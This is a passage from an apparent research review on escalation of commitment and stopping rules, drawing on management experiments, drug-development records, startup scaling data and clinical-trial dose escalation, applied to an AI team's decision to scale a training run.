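A successful pilot also differs from a casino win because it gives the team information rather than cash, although cash may follow if investors are impressed. In the decision model, information about the method should change p, but extra money in the bank should not make a bad run worth funding. Suppose two teams have the same pilot results, and one also receives an unrelated prize of $500,000. If the team with the prize chooses a larger run than the other team, and both could have afforded it, that looks like a house money effect. A team that chooses a larger run because its pilot succeeded may be acting sensibly.

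In an experiment with 366 participants, which Nickel and colleagues summarize, Roeth and colleagues (2020) found that negative feelings increased escalation overall. When people felt positive, deciding intuitively reduced it. A good mood therefore doesn't necessarily cause escalation, which gives some reason to worry less about whether the team is excited and more about what it now believes.

### How earlier mistakes affect the next project

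People also bring their mistakes from one project to the next. Nickel and colleagues studied managers who made decisions about new products in their real jobs, comparing those who had continued a bad project with those who had dropped a good one.

In the first study, 126 managers in Europe read about an airbag sensor that had already cost €15.68 million and would need another €3 million to launch. The company required profits above €500,000 a year, sales above €30 million and a market share above 30%. The sensor was forecast to miss all three targets, with profits of €250,000, sales of €21.5 million and a market share of 22.5%. Before deciding, each manager read about an earlier brake sensor. Half read that they had supported its launch and it had failed. The others read that they had advised against launching it and a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product.

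Managers who had missed the successful product were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. This effect is small to moderate. Failure type and the other factors in the analysis together explained only about 5% of the variation in answers. Across both groups, 47% recommended continuing a project that had failed every stated target.

The second study, with 176 managers in the United States, included something closer to an early win. Participants began with a new adhesive worth an estimated $3 million, twice the average for the company's past successes. They named it and wrote a short pitch. They then had to continue or drop a second project, a self-repairing concrete, on evidence that barely favored either choice. Whatever they decided, they learned it had been a mistake. When they returned to the adhesive, its estimated value had fallen to $1.17 million,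 and they could sell the technology immediately for $1.8 million. Selling was worth $630,000 more, but 64% recommended continuing.

Every participant saw the adhesive's promising start, so we can't tell from the study how many would have continued without it. The study does show that managers can give up a substantial gain to stay with a project that once looked excellent. Managers who had just dropped the concrete were again more willing to continue, by about 0.7 points. The groups were not randomly assigned, because the managers' own choices determined which mistake they made. Even so, these managers were less ready to drop another project, although one would expect the opposite of people who had already dropped one.

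Neither study included managers without a previous mistake, so the difference could mean that missing a success makes people persist, that backing a failure makes them cautious, or both. Nickel and colleagues predicted that anticipated regret would explain the difference. Managers who expected to regret stopping persisted more, but the earlier mistake did not reliably change how much regret they expected, except among those with particular motivational styles.

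People may become more cautious after backing a failure. Ku (2008), also covered in the review by Nickel and colleagues, ran two experiments with 121 participants and found that people who regretted an earlier escalation escalated less in a later task. A young team whose first project has gone well hasn't had this experience. A member who once shelved an idea that then made a rival famous may argue especially hard for the larger run.

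### From one person's choice to a team's decision

Almost all of these experiments asked individuals what they would do in an invented company. Huang and colleagues (2019) came closer to a real team by studying 66 teams over 569 rounds of a simulation. According to Nickel and colleagues' summary, a group's hope increased escalation more strongly than its fear reduced it, and the effect worked through the group's engagement. An early win is an obvious source of hope, though hope isn't the same as past success. The result may also mean that one worried member can't be relied on to balance several hopeful ones.

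Kier and colleagues (2022) found that a team's recommendation to persist made the person in charge more likely to continue with a losing project. They tested this in an experiment with 261 participants and a conjoint experiment in which another 216 made 7,776 decisions. The effect was stronger for experienced entrepreneurs and people who like to keep moving, and weaker for people who prefer to compare alternatives. If everyone on a team saw the same early win, their agreement adds little new evidence, so asking them is a weak check on a founder's decision.

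It is harder to say how far the percentages would carry over. Senior managers may not behave like business students, for example. In an earlier experiment on senior managers, 27 of 41 stopped. When Biyalogorsky and colleagues repeated part of it, 12 of their 20 participants stopped. The similar rates are reassuring, but samples this small could hide a difference of 20 percentage points. Culture may matter too. The review *Sunk cost* cites research by Khan and colleagues (2000) in which South and East Asian managers were more willing than North American managers to let past spending influence hypothetical decisions.

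Real stakes could make people more or less willing to stop. Somebody who might lose their own savings has a strong reason to read the evidence carefully, but a founder also benefits privately from continuing, which a student reading about a truck valve does not. The experimenters also gave participants a forecast and a sale price to compare, while an AI team has to produce its own forecast, usually from less conclusive evidence. That leaves more room for wishful thinking, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to call the decision to continue a mistake. Some participants may have doubted the forecast they were given, and real managers are sometimes right to do so.

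A larger problem is that experiments on failing projects don't measure how large a step people take when things are going well. A better experiment could give every team the same five pilot results, three wins and two losses, but vary the order. With the numbers used earlier, these results leave a 28% chance that the method scales, regardless of order. If teams that saw the wins first chose larger training runs, the difference would be due to early success rather than better evidence. To cover other forms of capability escalation, the teams could also choose how much autonomy to give the model and how many people can access it.

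## Records of small drug developers and startups

Drug companies commit real money each time they decide how far to go after a trial ends without bad news. Guedj and Scharfstein built their decision model to explain records of these decisions. They wanted to know whether companies with only one or two drugs in development continue where companies with many would stop.

The researchers started from abstracts of Phase I cancer trials presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology between 1990 and 2002, and followed each drug through a commercial database. They chose cancer partly because they could compare cancer drugs by how often tumors shrink. The analysis covers the 235 drugs that belonged to public companies. A company counted as early-stage if its yearly revenue was below $30 million in 2000 prices, which usually meant it had no drug on the market. The typical early-stage company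 spent about $18 million a year on research, and the typical mature company spent about $1.6 billion.

### More drugs in Phase II, with weaker results

Early-stage companies moved 61.4% of their drugs from Phase I to Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3% for mature companies. But on average, tumors shrank in only 6% of patients in the early-stage companies' Phase II trials, compared with 12% in mature companies' trials. Only 13.6% of the drugs the early-stage companies had moved forward quickly went on to Phase III within three years, compared with 34.9% for mature companies.

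| | Mature companies | All early-stage companies | Early-stage, cash under $30 million | Early-stage, cash over $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 96 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 59 (61.4%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 8 (13.6%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |

The difference in the first decision hardly changed when Guedj and Scharfstein adjusted for the Phase I results, the novelty of the drug and the size of its market. The evidence for a difference in tumor response is weaker. Among the 108 Phase II trials that followed a quick move from Phase I, the unadjusted gap was 4.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. It grew to 5.9 points and became significant when they adjusted for the type and stage of cancer and for patients' earlier treatments.

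The drugs' status at the end of the study is more direct evidence of reluctance to stop. Mature companies had discontinued or apparently stopped working on 43% of their drugs, compared with 25% for early-stage companies. Mature companies still had 19% of their drugs in Phase II, while early-stage companies had 42%, though some of the latter may have been moving slowly rather than failing.

### Companies with money in the bank

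Early-stage companies with more than $30 million in cash were the most likely to press on. Within two years, they moved 75.6% of their drugs into Phase II, where the average tumor response was only 4%. Early-stage companies with less cash moved 50.9% forward, not much more than mature companies did.

This matters for a team that has just raised money because it no longer has to persuade outsiders to fund its next step. An average Phase II trial cost large companies $23.5 million, so a company with $30 million could often pay for one without asking investors what they thought of the Phase I results. Suppose the eight-person team raises $2 million because its first pilot went well. Its members could then start a $500,000 training run as soon as they agreed among themselves, whereas a month earlier they would have had to convince an outsider that the run made sense.

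Guedj and Scharfstein could not assign cash at random, so companies with a lot of it may have differed in other ways. The cash-rich companies had worse Phase II results, the opposite of what we would expect if investors had simply given more money to companies with better drugs. But optimistic managers may be both good at raising money and slow to stop. In that case, a large bank balance would be a warning sign of slowness to stop but not its cause, and paying the money out in stages would help less than one would expect from the figures.

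The 3.2% that reached Phase III is one drug out of 31, and three more would have raised it to 13%. The figure also counts only moves made within three years. When Guedj and Scharfstein used a method that includes slower moves, the cash-rich companies' drugs moved from Phase II to Phase III at about 35% of the mature companies' rate, and the other early-stage companies' drugs at about 45%. The evidence that cash affects the move into Phase II is stronger. By the same method, cash-rich companies made that move at 2.2 times the mature companies' rate. Early-stage companies with less cash made it at 1.2 times the mature companies' rate, a difference from mature companies that could be chance.

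Most eight-person AI teams are private, and the study leaves out 65 drugs that belonged to private companies. Venture capitalists, who fund many such companies, usually pay in stages, which should make it harder to continue with a poor project. However, Guedj and Scharfstein point out that some venture capitalists may want a company to reach a later trial because that makes it easier to sell its shares to the public. Such an investor would push a team to continue.

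### Other explanations for the drug results

A low bar for continuing cannot explain all of these results. A company that lowers its bar adds weak drugs to Phase II but keeps the strong ones, so at least as large a share of its original drugs should reach Phase III. Yet only 8% of the early-stage companies' original drugs reached Phase III by the quick route, compared with 16% of the mature companies'. Early-stage companies may have started with worse drugs or run their trials less well. They may also have run out of money, since an average Phase III trial cost large companies $86.3 million. They were probably slower too, because by the end of the study 23% of their drugs were in Phase III, awaiting approval or on sale, not far below the mature companies' 27%.

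Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that small companies accept worse odds because they are pursuing bigger payoffs. Early-stage companies' drugs were about as novel as the others, and the seven that reached the market had average first-year sales of $12.7 million, compared with $99.7 million for mature companies' drugs. Large companies have bigger sales forces, though, so the same drug might have earned less if a small company sold it.

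Inexperience is a more serious alternative explanation for small companies' failures in later trials. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005), in *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, studied about 1,900 drugs for all kinds of disease, developed by more than 900 companies. They estimated that a company with one earlier Phase II drug had a 69% chance of completing Phase II with its next, compared with 81% for a company that had tested 25. In Phase III, the chance rose from 51% with one earlier drug to 81% with 30. Experience made little difference in Phase I trials, which are smaller and simpler. On this view, small companies' drugs fail in later phases because large trials are hard to run, whether or not the companies are reluctant to stop.

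However, when Danzon and colleagues allowed each of the 22 largest companies to have its own success rate, experience no longer had a statistically significant effect among the rest. The advantage may therefore come from something else about very large companies. Inexperience at running trials also does not explain why early-stage companies start more Phase II trials. Danzon and colleagues suggest that experienced companies may screen their drugs more strictly after Phase I, which is close to Guedj and Scharfstein's view.

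Other results in the same data fit poorly with Guedj and Scharfstein's argument. Drugs that small companies developed on their own did about as well in Phase II as the average drug. Companies that moved a larger share of their drugs from preclinical testing into human trials also had more success in Phases I and II, although careless screening should have led to less. But whether a drug completes a phase depends partly on the company's decision to continue, so a company that is reluctant to stop can look successful by this measure. Tumor response is less affected by that reluctance.

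The two studies also found different results for drugs with outside partners. According to Danzon and colleagues, drugs that small companies licensed to large ones were 13 percentage points more likely than average to complete Phase II, perhaps because large companies pick good drugs or run better trials. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, 62.5% of early-stage companies' drugs had a partner at Phase I, but the partnered drugs moved forward about as often as the rest. A partner may improve the work without making anyone more willing to stop it, especially if the partner shares in the payoff.

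### How good a drug has to be before a company continues

The share of projects a company continues is a poor measure of its caution, because it depends on both the quality of the projects and the company's standards. In *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009) tried to separate the two factors. They followed 3,311 US projects, which entered preclinical testing between 1980 and 1994, until 2005. They studied the decision to begin testing a drug in people, an earlier gate than the one Guedj and Scharfstein studied.

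Arora and colleagues used the rule that a disinterested owner would follow if there were nothing to gain from stopping. A drug goes ahead only if its chance of approval exceeds a bar, which equals the cost of the trials divided by the value of an approved drug. They assumed that market size, competition and whether a company is public affect the bar but not whether the drug works. This let them estimate each group's bar separately from the quality of its drugs.

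Biotechnology companies founded in 1988 or later took an estimated 30% of their projects into human trials, compared with 57% for established drug companies. The model implies that these newer companies were less cautious, and that they rejected a larger share of their drugs because more of them were poor. They required an estimated 3% chance of success to begin human trials, while established companies required 13%. Biotechnology companies founded before 1988 were close to the established companies, at 11%.

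This weakly supports the idea that young companies accept worse odds. In the version of the model with the most controls, the difference in the bar between young biotechnology companies and established ones was not statistically significant, and the difference between younger and older biotechnology companies was only marginally significant. The model also relies on its assumption about markets to separate companies' standards from the quality of their drugs. If companies abandon drugs halfway through trials for commercial reasons, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge some do, the model will underestimate the quality of those drugs.

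Even if the lower bar is real, its cause is uncertain. Managers may have poor incentives or poor judgment, or they may deliberately take long shots because a failed startup has few assets to lose. Arora and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They also could not rule out that young companies were worse at developing drugs, or that regulators' requirements were harder for biotechnology products to meet.

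In the interviews, managers said established companies used routines and financial models to decide which drugs moved to the next stage. Many of the smaller companies lacked this discipline, and their founders could be strongly biased toward their own drugs. The oldest surviving biotechnology companies had adopted similar financial models. This suggests that gates could help a small team, but these companies' success may have paid for the routines rather than resulted from them.

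A low bar for advancing a drug can also be sensible for a company that has only one, because funding it doesn't mean turning down another, as it often does at a mature company. Guedj and Scharfstein would answer that the company could return the money to its shareholders. They would be right if the Phase II trials lost money on average, but neither study measured this, and a trial with a poor chance of success can still be worth running.

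### Startups that expand in their first year

Like an AI team, most startups need no regulator's permission to expand. In *When do startups scale?*, Lee and Kim (2024) studied when startups do this, using 6.3 million job postings by more than 38,000 US startups founded after 2010. Startups rarely announce that they have begun to scale, so Lee and Kim used the date each one first advertised for a manager or a salesperson. They reasoned that a company makes these hires when it stops mainly working out its idea and starts building an organization to sell it.

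Startups took four years on average to reach this point. Those that reached it within six to twelve months of founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where both researchers work. This difference is relative, so if 50 of every 100 other startups failed, 60 to 70 of every 100 early scalers would.

Lee and Kim found no evidence that early scalers were more likely to be acquired or go public, which might have justified their higher failure rate. The link between early scaling and failure was especially strong for platform companies, which connect groups of users, as Uber connects drivers and passengers. People who recommend very fast growth usually have such companies in mind, and argue that a startup must expand before competitors copy it. Yet the Strategic Management Society reports that startups that entered a market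 with no competitors tended to scale later than others.

Early scalers were also less likely to use A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Lee and Kim suggest that scaling early cuts this learning short and commits the company to an idea that too few customers want. Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that founders get excited by early demand, raise money and hire a sales force, but that the early validation "often ends up being not scalable." Lee once ran a startup that failed after following investors' advice to move fast.

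That account closely matches the situation of the eight-person team, but the job postings can't confirm it because scaling is timed from a company's founding, with no record of which startups had an early success or how good the evidence for it was. The comparison is also only a correlation. A startup might advertise for salespeople in its first year because its product is not selling, and a founder impatient enough to hire early may make other poor decisions. In either case, waiting would not have saved the company. Randomly assigning when startups hire would settle the matter, but few founders would agree to it.

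Failure is also an imperfect measure of bad judgment. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* follows technology startups as they adopt A/B testing. Few used it, but those that did had more page views and introduced more new features. Older companies that tested were more likely to scale, while younger ones failed faster. Faster failure may be a benefit of testing if it shows founders that an idea is bad before they spend years on it. In a record of company closures, a team that stopped at a well-designed gate could look the same as one that ran out of money.

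### Successful companies and the ability to change course

In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) followed established US airlines and trucking companies over ten years in which the government deregulated both industries. The companies that had been more successful before deregulation were more likely to keep their old strategies afterward, and performance declined at companies that kept them.

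In an accompanying laboratory study, Audia and colleagues looked for the psychological causes. People who had succeeded were more satisfied with their performance and more confident in their strategy. They also set higher goals and sought less information from critics.

These companies persisted with a strategy, which is different from taking a bigger step. Audia and colleagues stress that persistence is often wise, because a company that keeps doing what works gets better at it, but persistence hurt these companies when conditions changed. An AI team can change its own conditions by scaling up, since a method that suits a small model may not suit a large one. But Audia and colleagues defined success as a series of good results, and did not expect a mixed record to have the same effect. One good pilot may produce much less confidence than years of profit.

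Other research suggests that success can make it easier for companies to sell or close parts of their business. *De-commitment to losing strategic action* (Hayward and Shimizu, 2006), the source of the earlier argument that strong performance gives managers a sense of security, compared 68 companies that had sold poorly performing acquisitions with 68 that had kept theirs. Vidal (2013) found that selling or closing parts of the business helped strong companies continue to grow, so a sale is not necessarily a sign of distress. The two sets of findings may be compatible, since a company can sell one bad acquisition without giving up the strategy that made it successful.

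Who made the original decision may also matter. Marius Guenzel studied mergers in which the buyer had agreed to pay a fixed number of shares, so stock market movements changed the price after the deal was binding, and some buyers paid more than others by luck. When the cost rose from the lower to the upper quartile, the rate at which buyers later sold the acquired business fell by 8–9%. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in office. This is better evidence than most laboratory studies provide, because the price varied almost at random and the money was real. The study concerns past spending rather than past success, but it gives a young team a reason to worry about its later decisions, since the people who started the project will usually still be in charge.

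### How far the records apply to an AI team

Like an early-stage drug company, the eight-person team has one main project and members who judge their own results, and a successful funding round can free it from outside questions. None of these features depends on the technology, so the tendency to continue on worse odds could plausibly appear in AI too.

However, drug developers reach this gate with different evidence from an AI team that has had an early win. A drug that completes Phase I has usually been shown to be tolerable, but there is little evidence yet that it works. Guedj and Scharfstein had hoped that cancer trials would be more informative, because they test the drug in patients from the start, but the Phase I results did little to explain which drugs moved on. Early-stage companies were therefore continuing without bad news rather than after a striking success. They also had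 few cheap ways to learn more, and a Phase II trial may have been the only way to find out whether the drug worked. An AI team can often repeat a small pilot within days, so it has less excuse for paying for a large run on weak evidence.

Trial records and job postings also capture only publicly visible steps. If small AI teams over-extend mainly by giving their models more tools or autonomy, similar records of training runs and releases would miss most of the over-extension.

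The most important difference is who a mistake harms. When a drug fails to shrink tumors or a startup closes, investors lose money and employees lose their jobs. Trial patients bear some risk, but they have agreed to it, and the company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. An AI team can release a model to the public as soon as it decides to, and criminals can then use it against people who never agreed to the risk. These records can help a team judge how strict its futility rule should be, but they are almost no help in writing a safety rule.

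## Experiments on whether rules set in advance change decisions

The obvious way to avoid staying too long with a project that once looked good is to write down the stopping conditions before the results arrive. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested this on senior executives in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. They found that executives shown a new product whose launch had failed had a strong bias toward keeping it going. They then tested whether five decision aids would weaken that bias.

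The bias fell only a little when executives received better information or committed at launch to a decision rule they had specified themselves. It fell much more when they committed to a predetermined rule, and slightly more than that when a new decision maker chose whether to continue or stop. None of these aids removed the bias completely.

Both kinds of rule were precommitments made at launch, so writing the rule early was not enough. The less successful executives wrote their own rules, and the eight-person team would be doing the same if it wrote its own go/no-go rule before its repeat runs.

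### Why the author of a rule might matter

A rule written in advance protects a team from changing its standard later, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs the team holds when writing it. In the decision model, 20% of similar methods scale, so a method that wins two of five pilots has a 34% chance of success, below the 50% the disinterested owner needs. If enthusiasm had persuaded the team that 40% of similar methods scale, it would calculate a 58% chance from the same result and could set two wins as its threshold. The team can follow that rule exactly and still start a run it should have turned down.

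A private benefit can lower the standard in the same way. The manager in the model continues at 35%, so even with the correct figures, that manager would find a rule that yields 34% almost acceptable. Both problems are worse because a team will naturally write the rule for its larger run just after its early win, when it is most likely to overestimate its method.

People may also feel free to change a rule they wrote themselves. Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger (2024), in *Does goal revision undermine self-regulation through goals?*, asked people to set themselves a goal for an online task, either a few days ahead or right at the start. Some of those who set goals early unexpectedly got a chance to revise them. Kaiser and colleagues found that people revised their early goals whether or not they were offered that chance, which suggests that revision is an important reason people miss their goals.

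Yet the early goals were more ambitious than goals set at the start, and people who had set them did more work. So a self-set target that nobody enforces can change behavior even if people don't stick to it strictly. It is less clear that this applies to a stopping rule, because the people in this experiment needed a reason to keep working at a task, and a stopping rule has to get a research team to give up a project it enjoys.

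The experiments by Lee and colleagues (2024), which Nickel and colleagues summarize, are closer to the team's problem because people escalated most when they had set the goal themselves. A goal describes what a project should achieve and a stopping rule describes when to give up on it, but a founding team writes both. If people hold on harder to goals they chose, the team will be most attached to its goal when it has to apply its rule.

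If the executives in the 1997 experiments wrote lenient rules, they needed somebody else to write them, whereas if they wrote strict rules and then ignored them, they needed somebody else to apply them. The ranking of the five aids doesn't show which explanation is right, or how well an outsider's rule would work in real research. Researchers who design an experiment know when stopping is the better choice, so they can supply a sensible rule. Someone outside an AI team may know too little about the method to say what size of gain would be convincing, and a badly chosen rule could stop good work.

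### When a project only just misses the minimum

Other research had suggested that a minimum target would help. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to make people with losing projects more responsive to the evidence. One of the three most effective was to set minimum levels of performance and agree to change policy if the project missed them. The other two were to make bad outcomes less threatening and to hold people accountable for how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

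The finding about accountability is now in doubt. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists a 2021 retest by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They then tested a stronger form of accountability on a larger sample and again found no effect. The atlas lists no retest of the finding on minimum targets.

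A minimum can even make people more likely to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 business master's students, many of them working professionals, a valve company case adapted from one used by Boulding and colleagues. Half played product managers who decided whether to launch a new valve, ran it for two years and then decided whether to keep investing. The other half made only the second decision, for a product that someone else had launched and managed. Within each half, some participants learned that the valve's market share had to be at least 25%, and the rest learned of no minimum.

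The valve then narrowly missed the minimum. Its share was 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two, so anyone applying the minimum should have stopped. But 72.6% of the people with a minimum continued, compared with 50.8% of those without one. Liang repeated the study with a much weaker product, for which the minimum was 10% and the final share was 9.5%. This time the instructions also said that the company should end the project if the product missed the minimum, but 60% of the people who read this continued.

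| Who made the second decision | Minimum share and result | Continued with a minimum | Continued without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who launched the valve | 25%, missed at 23.75% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Somebody new | 25%, missed at 23.75% | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| The person who launched the valve | 10%, missed at 9.5% | 65% | 60% |
| Somebody new | 10%, missed at 9.5% | 56% | 25% |

Among people who had launched the valve, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The minimum mainly affected the newcomers. They were much more willing to stop than the people who had launched the valve when there was no minimum, but about as likely to continue when there was one.

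Liang thinks a minimum becomes a goal in its own right. People compare the result with the minimum instead of the company's original, higher target, so the shortfall looks small. They also try harder as a goal gets close, a tendency Hull described in the 1930s after watching rats speed up as they approached food. In the first version of the study, participants with a minimum rated the valve's performance as less bad, averaging 4.2 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.0 for the others. They also thought its objective was easier to reach.

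A less worrying interpretation is that some participants drew a reasonable conclusion about the product from the minimum, but gave too little weight to the fact that it was supposed to be binding. A company that would accept a 25% share presumably expects to make money at 25%, which is useful information for a newcomer.

The second version of Liang's study deserves less weight because its percentages and test results fit only 94 people, although 121 should have remained after Liang excluded those who had declined to launch. Liang also tested only narrow misses, and participants might well have stopped projects more often after a large miss. Liang's students only read about the minimum, and the newcomers in particular had promised nothing to anyone, whereas the executives in 1997 had committed themselves to their predetermined rule. This difference could explain why a rule supplied by others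 helped in one experiment and backfired in the other.

Narrow misses will be common at an AI team's gate, because five pilots can produce only six possible scores. Suppose the rule requires four wins in five, which gives an 86% chance that a passing method scales, and the team gets three. Somebody proposes one more run, it wins, and the team counts four wins and goes ahead. If the team always allowed one extra run after three wins, 7% of the methods that don't scale would pass instead of 3%, and the chance that a passing method scales would fall to 76%, which is still enough for the disinterested owner. The extra run would also let 90% of the methods that do scale pass, up from 74%.

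The damage comes from allowing another run each time. If the team keeps going until it gets its fourth win, every method with three wins eventually passes, so the rule becomes "at least three wins" and the chance drops to 59%. If the team does the same for methods with two wins, the chance drops to 34%, low enough that even the manager in the decision model would stop. Each extra run would seem reasonable to the people proposing it. A rule can account for this by setting in advance how many extra runs the team may do after a near miss.

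### Handing the decision to somebody new

Liang's results support the other remedy that worked in 1997, giving the decision to someone new. Among newcomers who had no minimum, 35.5% continued with the valve, compared with 66.7% of the people who had launched it. With the weaker product, the figures were 25% and 60%.

There is less evidence from outside the classroom. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this advice in a working organization because most of the research behind it had used students. They found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. FORRT also lists a 2022 retest by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt of Staw's idea that changing who is responsible reduces escalation, and records the outcome as mixed.

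Bringing in a new decision maker may not help if that person takes the original one's perspective. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) gave 55 students a version of Staw's experiment in which an earlier participant had already put $5 million into a division that then did badly. The students had a further $10 million to divide between that division and a better one. Those who had imagined how the earlier participant thought and felt while making the choice gave the failing division $5.29 million on average, compared with $3.87 million from those told to stay objective.

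The pattern was similar in an experiment that used a story about hiring. The 54 student participants reviewed an employee whose first big project had run over time and budget and who had failed to win an important contract. Students who had earlier imagined a day in the life of the manager who hired him gave him larger raises and more vacation days.

The last experiment in the 2009 version is the most relevant to a small team, because the newcomers knew nothing about the person they replaced. The participants were 33 economics students, whose training should have taught them to ignore past spending. Some first wrote about a time they had worked with others to complete a task, and the rest about a time they had worked alone. The first group then gave the failing division $5.45 million, and the second gave it $3.33 million. The first group also felt worse about themselves after seeing the poor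 results, as if the earlier choice had partly been theirs, and this feeling statistically accounted for part of the difference in investment.

The samples are small, and two of the three results only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Gunia and colleagues later published a version with four experiments. Even the students who felt connected to their predecessor split the money about evenly, so the connection made them less willing to abandon the failing division but didn't make them strongly favor it. None of the three experiments included people who had made the first choice themselves, so the results show that a sense of connection makes a newcomer less useful, but they can't show how much of the benefit of using a newcomer remains.

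For an AI team, this rules out some convenient candidates. A former colleague of the founders who shares their background and hopes the project works is likely to see the decision as they do. Gunia and colleagues point out that working in the same department or attending the same university can create a connection. A newcomer also must not start with high expectations, since Biyalogorsky and colleagues found that a favorable first opinion could keep people in a failing project even if they had no part in launching it. An investor who has just bought shares because of the early win would be unsuitable for both reasons.

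A standard finding is that people involved in the first assessment of a project tend to stick with it later, and the usual remedy is to change the decision maker. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) argue in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* that this can backfire in real options, where a firm pays for one stage and keeps the right to stop before the next. One possible reason is that the person who paid for the first stage remembers that it was a test, while a newcomer sees a project the firm has already chosen to support.

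This matters because a sensible AI team would run this kind of staged project. It may be safer to involve an outsider from the start, when the team writes the rule, than to bring in a stranger after the results arrive. An outsider involved from the start would know what the first stage was supposed to find out. But someone who follows a project for months may grow attached to it.

### Advice and planned moments to think

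Replacing the decision maker is a lot to ask of eight people who own their project, but outside advice may achieve part of the same effect. In *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*, Behrens and Ernst (2014) tested such advice on 137 research and development managers. The managers had to decide in a stage-gate system whether to continue a project they had chosen earlier, when losses were probable and growing. Visual decision aids and a consultant's advice each made them less likely to keep funding it, and the two together had the strongest effect.

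Visual aids helped, which seems to conflict with the 1997 finding that better information did little. The difference may be that a good chart makes bad news harder to overlook without adding new facts. If the executives in the 1997 study understood their figures and explained them away, more figures would not have helped.

Behrens and Ernst also found that the aids, used together, worked better before a product had reached the market than after. This is another reason for an AI team to ask for advice before a release, when it can still follow all of the advice. But a team can ignore advice, and if it chooses its own adviser, it can choose one who is likely to agree. Experiments on advice also tend to use advisers who are right, while a real adviser will sometimes tell a team to stop work that would have succeeded.

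A team can also plan when to stop and think without deciding in advance what it will conclude. Psychologists call a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that" an implementation intention. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments in which people who had planned to deliberate at a set point were less likely to stick with a failing course of action. The paper suggests that such plans make people more likely to process new information effectively.

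This finding is more hopeful for small teams than the failure of self-set rules in 1997, because people can make these plans for themselves. A plan to deliberate may work where a self-set rule does not because it gives the team nothing to dispute. The team only has to hold a meeting it has already agreed to, without admitting that its project has failed. Because the plan only requires a meeting, it can't ensure a good decision. If everyone arrives mistakenly believing that 40% of methods like theirs scale, they will reach the wrong answer even if they deliberate carefully.

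### How often to review a project

*A Behavioral Study on Abandonment Decisions in Multistage Projects* (2020) compared projects that people could review at every stage with projects that allowed fewer reviews. In theory, an extra review can't hurt a perfectly rational decision maker, who can ignore it. The study confirmed that people tend to abandon projects too late, but they also abandoned some too early. Research on escalation rarely examines early abandonment because its studies usually start with a project that ought to end.

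Frequent reviews of the team's pilots can cause it to stop early. If the team meets after every pilot and gives up at the first loss, a method must win all five, and two-thirds of the methods that scale would be rejected. If the team waited for all five results and required four wins, it would reject only about a quarter of them. The evidence from each pilot is the same in both cases, but frequent meetings encourage the team to react to each result separately.

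Frequent reviews can also cause late stops. A team that meets after every run and has no fixed number of runs can always decide that the next run will settle the matter. The number of reviews therefore matters less than whether the team can decide a review on a single result. The team could look at each result as it arrives, which it has to do anyway to catch errors, and still wait until the end of the series to make the go/no-go decision.

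One bad result can be enough for a safety rule, though it is usually too little for a futility rule. If a test after the second pilot finds that the model can do serious harm, waiting for the other three results adds risk and has no benefit.

### When the same people write the rule, run the work and judge it

In the experiments that worked best, somebody other than the project's managers either supplied the rule or made the final decision. An eight-person team usually has nobody independent to do either. The closest match to such a team in these experiments is the executives who wrote their own rules in 1997, and they did poorly.

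Making one of the eight the judge is probably not enough. Writing a short account of working with others made economics students more generous to a stranger's failed investment, and these eight people work together every day. The judge also saw the early win and probably shares the team's high opinion of the method. An outsider who spends an afternoon on the rule might do more good, particularly if they estimate how often similar methods scale before hearing how well this one did. That would address the mistake in the example, where the team's rule was too lenient because its starting estimate was twice as high as it should have been.

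If the team can't find anyone suitable, the experiments still give it reason to write a more exact rule. The rule can state what counts as a win, how many pilots the team will run and how many extra runs it will allow after a near miss. These details make it harder to lower the standard without noticing, though they don't ensure that the standard is right. Teams seem unlikely to add them unprompted. Liang cites research by Sarangee and colleagues (2014) in which no team reported using stopping rules to reduce escalation.

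The team can also make stopping the default. Liang's participants could overrule the minimum just by choosing to continue. If the team's access to computing power lapses after the fifth pilot unless an outsider renews it, the team would have to ask the outsider for an exception to continue against the rule. This would help if the team ignores the rule, but not if the rule is too lenient, because the outsider would renew access as soon as the method passed.

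All of these experiments concern futility rules, where participants had to admit that a disappointing product was unlikely to pay. Rules that participants set for themselves had little effect even when the sales figures favored stopping. There is less reason to rely on such rules for safety, because every result except the safety test may favor continuing. If a team can find an outsider to judge only one of its rules, it should probably choose the safety rule.

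## How clinical trials move between phases, and how well the rules are kept

Medical researchers have used safety rules, futility rules and outside judges for decades. Unlike experiments with invented companies, their trials show how well such rules work when careers, money and patients' health depend on the result.

### Raising the dose three patients at a time

The closest medical parallel to capability escalation is a Phase I trial of a new cancer drug, in which doctors start with a low dose and raise it in steps, much as a team could gradually give a model more autonomy. The most common way to decide each step is the 3+3 design, which *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* describes. Three patients get a starting dose that animal tests or experience with other diseases suggest is safe, and the doctors watch for serious side effects. If none of the three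 has one, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if none of those three has a serious side effect. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, the doctors stop raising the dose.

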